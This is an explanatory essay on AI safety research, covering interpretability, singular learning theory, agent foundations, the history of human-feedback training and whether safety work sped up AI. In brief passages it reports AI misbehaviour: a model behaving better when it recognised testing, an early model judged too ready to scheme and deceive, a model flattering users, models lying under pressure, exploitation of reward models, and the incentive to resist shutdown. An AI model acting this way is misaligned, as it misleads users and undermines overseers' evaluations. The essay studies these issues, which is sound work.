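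For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three tokens. An observer's belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The observer never becomes completely certain, and each new token moves the belief state to another point. Because the same few rules apply again and again, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers could calculate this fractal without looking at a network.

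They then trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences without giving it any information about the hidden states. For every possible input, they recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct belief states. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared.

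A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't really there, so the controls are important:

- The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it didn't simply come from the design of the network.
- The researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and still found the pattern in the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, keeping the overall fractal the same, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

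The researchers also tested a process that emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between belief states closely matched the distances between the network's internal representations of them (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Distances between next-token predictions matched much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had evidently kept information about the more distant future, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

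This second result confirms the theory less clearly. The researchers found the pattern only when they combined all the layers, not in the final layer or any other single layer. Their theory allows this, because a network can discard distinctions that no longer affect its output, but it didn't predict which layers would hold the information. Combining layers also gives the regression more inputs.

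Any system that predicts these sequences well enough must somehow keep the information in the belief states, so finding that information in a good predictor is close to guaranteed. But the theory did not guarantee that a linear regression could read it out. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without storing the belief states in this linear form, so the experiment did teach researchers something about what ordinary training produces. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs in the way the theory describes, or whether changing the internal pattern would change its predictions accordingly.

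### Beyond toy data

Later work has extended the result to other networks more than to realistic data. Another researcher found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. In 2025, members of the same group worked out how a transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text, approximates the belief updates. They again used processes like Mess3.

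The theory may also explain some earlier findings. Other researchers had trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the board. In a game where players can see everything, the position determines what can happen next, so the belief state is the position of the pieces. This is a good explanation, but it came after the discovery. Shai and colleagues suggest that their approach might also explain why language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but they leave that to future work.

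Natural language is far harder. The original processes had three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens, while modern language models use more than 50,000. Nobody can write down the hidden process that generates human writing, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief states and look for them. There would also be too many states for a network to give each one its own dimension. Just 20 unknown yes-or-no facts can combine in over a million ways, and a network might have only a few thousand numbers per token. It could store 20 separate probabilities if the facts were independent, but facts about the world rarely are. The network would have to compress its beliefs, and the original theory doesn't explain how.

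Shai and colleagues also made predictions testable on larger systems, such as how quickly a model should adapt to a new user as it reads more of a conversation. No AI developer appears to have changed a system because of this research. Still, critics of applied work say they want results like this one, in which a general theory developed for other reasons correctly predicted a complicated structure nobody had seen.

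### What interpretability found

Interpretability has attracted far more people and money than any other foundational area of AI safety. If funding can produce an understanding of AI systems, interpretability research should show signs of it.

The most useful finding of later foundational research so far is that networks often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. The Othello network is one example, since a simple linear calculation can recover the board from its activity. Researchers suspected this before they had much direct evidence, and the prediction has often held, though not always. Language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle, which doesn't reduce to a separate direction for each day.

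Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse coding tries to solve this by breaking the network's activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used it on a very small language model and found thousands of features that people could often recognise. A year later they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated answers, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

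In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how features influence one another in a later model. They found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often had candidate rhymes for a line active internally before it started that line. This is striking because the model produces one token at a time. But the finding comes from particular examples, and even on those, the methods explain only part of what the model does.

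Researchers also haven't agreed on what a feature is, a basic theoretical problem that Shai and colleagues point out. In their toy experiments, Shai's team knew the correct belief states in advance, so they could measure how close the network came to them. Someone who extracts a million features from a commercial model has no known correct answer to compare them with. Two methods can produce different sets of features, and both sets may look sensible to a person reading the labels.

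### The dispute over ambition

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and toward what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would start from specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the problems it expects later.

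Earlier that year, the team had reported that sparse coding, one of the field's most popular ideas, did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. A probe is a simple classifier trained to use a network's internal activity to tell apart examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent. Training one takes much less work than finding every feature, but it doesn't explain what the network is doing.

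Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a defence of the ambitious aim the same month. He argued that really understanding networks is worth the effort because methods that rely on today's models may fail on later ones. He also disputed that ambitious work lacks feedback. If researchers claim that a small part of a network performs some task, they can remove everything else and check whether that part still performs it.

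Gao and his colleagues recently trained transformers to have very few connections. In one, they found a tiny circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark, and they could describe almost completely how it worked. But these sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading commercial model this way soon. Gao's team would have to use what it learns from the sparse models to explain ordinary networks.

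The two sides disagree mainly about how valuable a partial explanation is. Suppose researchers could explain 95% of a network's activity, and the network gave a deliberately deceptive answer once in 10,000 conversations. The mechanism responsible might lie entirely in the other 5%. This supports Gao's view that a more complete understanding is worth pursuing, but it also shows how far the field would have to go before anyone could rely on such an understanding. A probe for deception could be useful much sooner if researchers have good examples to train it on, though it would be least reliable for deception unlike those examples.

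DeepMind's change of direction is at least some evidence that the ambitious programme was making slower progress than its supporters had hoped. Unlike Wentworth's fictional Bob, the team had spent years on the harder approach and had compared it with a simpler one. The team may also have moved partly because it wanted visible results, as other researchers have, since it works for a company with products to protect.

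Developers have used some of this research. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its work on probes had informed safeguards against misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found internal representations related to whether the model was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that its good behaviour in tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

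These uses are real but modest. They added a safeguard and improved an assessment, but they didn't change which kind of system the companies built, so they aren't examples of steering. They also relied on relatively simple tools, which work partly because networks often represent concepts as directions. Foundational research is supposed to discover general facts like this, so a funder who had supported only practical tools from the beginning might have ended up with fewer such tools.

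### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which underlies Timaeus's research, is meant to explain which solutions a network reaches during training. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed most of its mathematics long before large language models existed.

Ordinary statistical theory assumes that different parameter settings give different models, but in a neural network many settings can produce exactly the same behaviour. Some solutions therefore take up much more of the space of possible settings than others. Watanabe's theory measures this with a number called the learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions that take up more space. For example, suppose a tiny network has a single parameter *w*. If its error is *w*², the error is below 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01, and the learning coefficient is 1/2. If its error is *w*⁴, the error is below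 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide, and the learning coefficient is 1/4.

The theory predicts a trade-off between accuracy and room. With *n* training examples, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the solution for which this sum is lowest:

*n* × (average error) + (learning coefficient) × log *n*

Suppose a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution's error term is 10 higher and its complexity term is about 35 lower, so the learner selects it. These differences balance at about 4,200 examples, and beyond that the learner switches to the accurate solution. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect sudden changes in what a system has learned.

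Timaeus and its academic partners have found changes like this in very small networks. In small language models, their estimates of the learning coefficient change at about the same time as the models acquire new abilities, such as continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. But real networks learn by gradient descent, not by the Bayesian process in the theorem, and nobody predicted the stages beforehand. Detecting when a model acquires a dangerous tendency would be useful for safety, but so far no major developer is known to have changed its training because of the theory.

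### Agent foundations without experiments

After MIRI turned to policy, a few independent researchers and small groups kept working on agent foundations. Some study whether an agent can modify itself without changing its goals, and others ask when different minds will arrive at the same concepts. So few people now work in the field that a lack of results wouldn't prove much about its promise. A more basic problem is that outsiders struggle to see how anyone would find out if the theories were wrong.

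Alex Altair, who works in the field, tried to answer this objection in *Agent foundations* (2025). He says he finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would be relevant to his work, because he wants to understand very powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to create for an experiment. He doesn't think he could study current AI systems instead, because they don't display the phenomenon he is studying.

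Altair also thinks he doesn't lack data. Physicists have to infer the laws of the world from observation, but people already know the laws underlying AI, including the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out their consequences. He expects mathematics to answer open questions such as how many powerful systems would end up seeking resources and influence whatever their original goals were.

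Altair's best comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936, before anyone had built a modern one, and apparently without running experiments. *Agent foundations* also mentions cosmologists and the nuclear physicists who got the first reactors mostly right at the first attempt. Those comparisons help Altair's case less, because cosmologists have detailed observations of the sky, and nuclear physicists spent years measuring how atoms behave before they built a reactor.

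In the longest reply to his post, an anonymous critic from outside AI safety objected to nearly all of this. The critic argued that powerful agents may not exist yet, but people do, and so do AI systems that are easy to study and behave somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw no reason to trust it for the first dangerous systems, which will probably be just as messy. The critic also thought Altair was missing important data on how closely real systems resemble the agents in the theory.

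The critic also doubted that physics is a good model for the study of intelligence, and quoted an old argument of Ngo's. People who looked for simple laws of planetary motion eventually succeeded, but people who looked for similar laws of happiness or of successful companies might have spent years writing elegant equations that explained very little. Ngo has since become much more hopeful about agent foundations, but he hasn't shown whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or more like happiness and companies. The critic thought that computation might be a poor model too, because it may be unusually easy to formalise.

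Another commenter, aysja, replied that many of science's most important concepts began with philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about relativity and Turing's machines. Most such attempts fail, but so do most experiments, and a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that Einstein's ideas succeeded because other scientists later checked them against observations. An experiment can show researchers that they should give up an idea, but a proof can show only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the theorem is about the wrong thing.

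Altair is right that a researcher doesn't need to run an experiment every week, and that some useful theories come long before anyone can apply them. But the critic is right that somebody eventually has to connect the theory to real systems. Shai and colleagues show one way to do this. Computational mechanics describes an ideal predictor, which no trained network is, yet it implied a specific property that anyone could look for in small networks. Agent theorists could try the same with small networks trained to pursue goals in simple simulated worlds. They would first have to work out mathematically what their theory implies such a network should contain.

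## What has applied safety work achieved, and has it also sped up AI?

Unlike agent theorists, applied researchers can already check their ideas against real systems. If they change how they train a language model, they can usually find out within weeks whether it follows instructions better or makes up fewer facts. Developers have adopted many of their methods, and tests of dangerous abilities have changed how companies release models.

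*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) gives the fullest defence of this approach. Christiano worked on RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that few people will work on the subtle failures of a method that nobody has built, and that building it shows which of the predicted failures are real. More ambitious schemes, such as debate, also need a system that can learn from expensive human judgements. He adds that much of the older alignment research would matter only if human feedback were too expensive to use, and somebody had to try it to find out whether it was.

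Evaluations have most clearly affected releases when a company had already promised to act on the results. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4, released that May, people with access to the model made better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed the policy's threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security around its parameters.

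Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it was too ready to scheme and deceive. Anthropic released a later version after more training. These evaluations had real influence, but they didn't prevent the model's release, and Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

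### From backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward. This works well for a video game with a score, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to learn the reward from people instead. They were partly motivated by the worry that AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives.

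Their systems played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred in each pair. A second network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers trained the original system to earn a high predicted reward, had people compare clips of its new behaviour, and repeated the process.

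The reward model scores each moment in a clip. If the scores for two clips add up to *A* and *B*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*e*ᴬ / (*e*ᴬ + *e*ᴮ)

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 95% figure to 91%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so the reward model learns which behaviour people prefer but not whether any of it is good enough.

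The main achievement was a training method that needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons used in the robot experiments took less than an hour. People gave feedback on under 1% of a system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. However, the researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training because the system could otherwise exploit mistakes in the reward model.

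Christiano hoped to have a version of the method for language models by mid-2018, but the first project took until 2019. By then Geoffrey Irving had joined OpenAI and built a larger team, which had to write much of its own software while colleagues were developing GPT-2. A follow-up project on language models made the method look ready for commercial use.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

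1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The researchers trained the model from the first step to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements.

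The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. InstructGPT also did worse on some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. They said they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

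In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Developers have since changed many parts of the method. Anthropic has AI systems use written principles to make many of the comparisons. Reasoning models learn largely from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Learned rewards remain useful for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as helpfulness. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for its R1 model in 2025.

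The method's central weakness also remains, because training still rewards what people approve of, which isn't always good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could correct this quickly because the flattery was obvious, but an error that users found convincing might have lasted much longer.

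### Ngo's case against pragmatic alignment

Ngo thinks the success of human-feedback training is part of what went wrong. In the second post of *What just happened?*, he describes a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment". Its members accepted almost any argument that building more capable AI would help safety, and rarely challenged people who misused such arguments. He thinks this helped all three leading companies advance AI.

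At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed models that could discuss human values meaningfully. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because looking things up might make it more honest. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

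According to Ngo, Anthropic's first paper aimed to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. To do this, the company first had to build a general assistant that it could then make harmless. Ngo finds it absurd to describe this work as tackling alignment directly, because it also produced Claude's predecessor.

DeepMind may be the most important case for judging whether safety researchers can steer AI development. Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, says the few people thinking seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for language models instead. He helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's existing approach. If Ngo's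 account is right, an applied safety researcher changed which kind of AI a leading company built. But GPT-3 also came out in 2020, and its success might soon have changed DeepMind's plans anyway.

Some researchers also argued that faster progress now would make later progress slower and safer, because it would reduce the "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that companies might one day make all at once. Christiano defended RLHF this way, saying that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly. Ngo replied that safety researchers had made the same case for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. These arguments can't all be right, because acting on all of them would speed up everything that was supposed to hold AI back.

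Ngo concludes that "alignment research" is no longer reliably good for the world under any widely used definition. He expects the same problem with automated safety research. But he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad overall. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account.

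The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise increasingly capable AI, wrote one of the most substantial replies. This researcher agreed that there is no natural boundary between alignment and capabilities, but argued that showing the work sped AI up is not enough to show that it was a mistake. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment failures, the researcher reasoned, so almost any real progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. The reply added that things could have been worse, since current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they often reason in text that people can read.

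Ngo accepted that much has gone better than expected, but thought most of it was luck. The Anthropic researcher conceded that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect. They also said it would be a reason to change careers if good evidence showed that applied work had made things worse on balance.

People in AI safety outside applied research may also have sped up AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount how Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. That introduction could easily have done more to advance AI than most applied safety papers.

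### How much did human feedback speed AI up?

The dispute over RLHF is largely about ChatGPT. A UBS study estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He thinks it succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that human-feedback training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

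Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the small InstructGPT model that people preferred to a much larger GPT-3 model. He says the larger model had supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. But Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, so this result can't show what human feedback adds to imitation. A more relevant figure in their paper is that contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline with only the supervised training about 73% of the time. Contractors whose judgements weren't used in the training also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, about as often as those whose judgements were.

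This supports Ngo's view that the later steps mattered, but it doesn't show that a chatbot without them would have failed. Habryka and Ngo also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they believe wasn't trained with RLHF and which behaved in strange and hostile ways in early 2023. Habryka acknowledged that he was guessing, as an outsider, how Microsoft had trained it.

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and later raised the estimate by half. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total.

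| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | AI arrives a few days sooner |
| Christiano | An extra 2–5% of AI investment | One to two weeks sooner, or under a week if it lasts only a year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks sooner |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment | About $10 billion, later $15 billion |

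The first estimate is at least consistent with Christiano's guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But Habryka thought the extra money would bring AGI closer by three to five times as much as typical AI investment does. If the effect on timing rises in proportion, the estimate of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which would be easy to miss in an average.

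Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. One commenter replied that his work must then have had little benefit as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing useful things sooner still matters. That is fair, but getting a commercially valuable method sooner matters too. Anyone who discounts the harm because someone else would have caused it has to discount the benefit in the same way.

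### When safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a statistical version of Ngo's complaint about the blurred line. They examined whether models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) are simply the more capable models. They gathered results for dozens of language models on several capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

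A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. If five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability were ranked 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation would be 0.8. With a correlation that high, a developer could climb the safety ranking mostly by making its model more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present this kind of improvement as progress on safety.

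Scores on several popular benchmarks closely tracked capability, including tests of moral judgement, TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions) and a test of how well models hold a conversation. Measures of bias, resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and harmful behaviour in text games tracked it much less. On tests of knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The result could also depend on the formula used, since one common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy rose with capability, while another mostly didn't.

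These results are a good reason not to spend scarce safety money on problems that more capable models will solve anyway. They don't show that work on a correlated benchmark is worthless, or that it speeds up AI. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The models had the same architecture and differed only in human-feedback training, so a larger network can't explain the gain. The correlations can also change. When researchers introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

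In 2025, Ren and several of the same colleagues built a better test of honesty, called MASK. They asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. A false answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief. Larger models had more accurate beliefs, but they weren't more honest. So some safety properties don't improve automatically with capability, and researchers can measure them by separating what a model believes from what it says.

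### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy also tried to improve safety by buying influence at a leading company. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, according to its *OpenAI general support* (2017). It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as OpenAI liked. Holden Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money paid for.

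Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI $500,000 the year before, reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so being close to an important company seemed more useful than backing "any particular line of research". Karnofsky intended to use this access partly to encourage alignment work and high-quality basic research.

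Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties involved in the decision. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They had also advised on the MIRI grant. Their opinions about where the money should go weren't independent, though the disclosure doesn't show that anyone judged either grant unfairly.

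Critics argue that the grant helped OpenAI go faster. Its $10 million a year was a large sum for a company that spent roughly $30 million in 2017. They also say the partnership made OpenAI look responsible and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, and they doubt that Open Philanthropy got much influence in return. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days and she lost her seat.

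Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, thinks the critics are wrong about what would have happened without it. After reviewing messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money, and created its for-profit company, sooner than 2019. Alternatively, its other backers might have given more, since they had pledged up to $1 billion. He saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started. He even hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, though he was more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

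One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could afford 100 draws without the grant, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it could afford 300, the chance would rise only from 95% to 96%. Moskovitz considered this a bad analogy because investors also respond to a good story and to smaller successes. Under either view, the grant's effect depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere.

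His reply is plausible about the money, although he has an obvious interest in the answer. It is less convincing about reputation and recruitment, which could have mattered even if OpenAI hadn't needed the cash. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky got the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what difference any board member made. He also wasn't sure how much anyone could legally reveal. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders would learn much more from a public answer than from another argument about the money.

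### What would settle the question

Someone who wanted to know whether applied work had sped AI up on balance would need at least four things:

- How much sooner human-feedback training and similar methods arrived because safety researchers worked on them. The private plans of OpenAI, Google and other companies from 2017 to 2022 would help.
- How much the methods added to the products. OpenAI may have internal comparisons of ChatGPT with a version that had only learned to imitate good answers.
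- How much the products then changed investment and the pace of research.
- How much the same work reduced risk, and what other safety researchers could have done with the time that was lost.

The last item could easily decide the result. Suppose applied work brought dangerous AI forward by eight weeks, and each of those weeks would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Losing them would raise the chance by 0.4 percentage points, so applied work would be worth it if it lowered the chance by more than that. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 mattered little because so few people were working on safety then, and he expects most of the useful work to happen once systems are closer to being dangerous. Someone who thinks foundational research needs many years would think losing that week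 mattered more.

A history based on published work also misses cases where safety researchers withheld ideas that could have sped up AI. A commenter on the second post of *What just happened?* recalled a retreat held by the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague in early 2023. Researchers there discussed making language models more capable by giving them space to work through problems and better software around them. They decided not to write the ideas up, and got almost no credit for it. Other groups may have done the same.

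Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably work out counterfactuals on this scale. He would rather have researchers say publicly what their decisions depend on, and then admit when they turn out to be wrong. He suggests Amodei could have done this by publicly discussing an early intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities. Its employees and the wider field could then have responded when the company began advancing them.

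## Can early research funding change how a technology is built?

Funders can steer a technology only if they act before its design settles and have some idea which design they want. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought people seldom manage both. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become slow and expensive.

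Collingridge's best-known example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those problems are now familiar, but too many other things depend on the car for anyone to change it quickly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects usually show up only after people have deployed it widely and built institutions around it, which also makes the technology hard to change.

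To change how AI was built, a safety funder in 2005 would have had to guess that neural networks would become the dominant approach, work out what would be dangerous about them, and find something better. Foundational research could have helped find the dangers. The theory of corrigibility, for instance, identified an incentive to resist shutdown. But the theory applies to any agent that maximises expected utility, so it gave funders no reason to prefer one kind of network to another. To affect the choice of design, research has to help people compare designs as well as recognise their dangers.

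Collingridge distrusted prediction and wanted decisions that people could easily correct. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised keeping several designs available, preferring those whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little, and being wary of subsidising a favourite. Croy objects that flexibility also costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for, for the same reason that nobody can foresee the harms. He would settle for including some easily corrected designs among those under development. A small funder has a better chance of achieving this than of picking the winning design.

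### Why the same subsidy can work early and fail late

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled how one design comes to exclude another. Buyers arrive one at a time to replace an old machine, and each must choose design A or design B and keep it. The value of A to the next buyer is

*a* + *r* × (number of people who have already chosen A)

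where *a* is what A is worth at the start and *r* is how much each adoption adds. The value of B follows the same pattern with its own numbers. Adoption can add value because manufacturers learn from experience, or because users benefit from sharing a standard. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges: a railway gains more from a gauge that its neighbours also use.

Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 9 and gains 2. B would be much better in the long run, but the first buyer prefers A, which makes A worth 11 to the second buyer, who also chooses it. B stays at 9 forever. Now suppose a funder offers a subsidy of 2 to the next buyer who chooses B:

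| Earlier buyers of A | Value of A | Value of B | Value of B with the subsidy | Next buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 11 | B |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 11 | Either |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 11 | A |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 11 | A |

If the funder pays the first buyer 2 to choose B, B is worth 11 to the second buyer and A is still worth 10, so everyone after that chooses B without a subsidy. Once ten people have bought A, the same payment wouldn't change the next buyer's choice. The funder would have to cover a gap of 11 for that buyer, then 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 for the five after that, a total of 36, before B could compete without help. Arthur concluded more generally that small subsidies can't revive a design that has lost, but large ones can drive out the winner.

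Real buyers have different needs, and Arthur's main model includes two kinds of buyer. Suppose half the buyers start out preferring A by 3 and the other half prefer B by 3, they arrive in random order, and each adoption adds 1 to that design's value for later buyers. Once one design leads by four adoptions, every later buyer chooses it, including those who started out preferring the other. Until then, A's chance of reaching that lead first is (4 + A's current lead) ÷ 8, which is 50% at the start.

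A funder who pays for one extra adoption of B at the beginning raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. If A is already two ahead, the same payment raises it from 25% to 37.5%, an equal gain. Once A is ten ahead, the payment has no effect. So in this version the funder doesn't need to be first, as long as the money arrives before lock-in. But the funder can never prove that the money mattered, since B had a good chance of winning anyway.

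*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that people's expectations can make lock-in worse, because a design becomes more attractive when buyers expect it to win. But lock-in isn't inevitable. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, and two designs can share a market if both eventually stop improving. Economists also dispute how often a worse design has won. Arthur called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient", but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later challenged the evidence that its main rival was faster.

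### The navy's reactor

Nuclear power is the standard example of early funding locking in a design. Nearly all power reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas coolant. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it extensively. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

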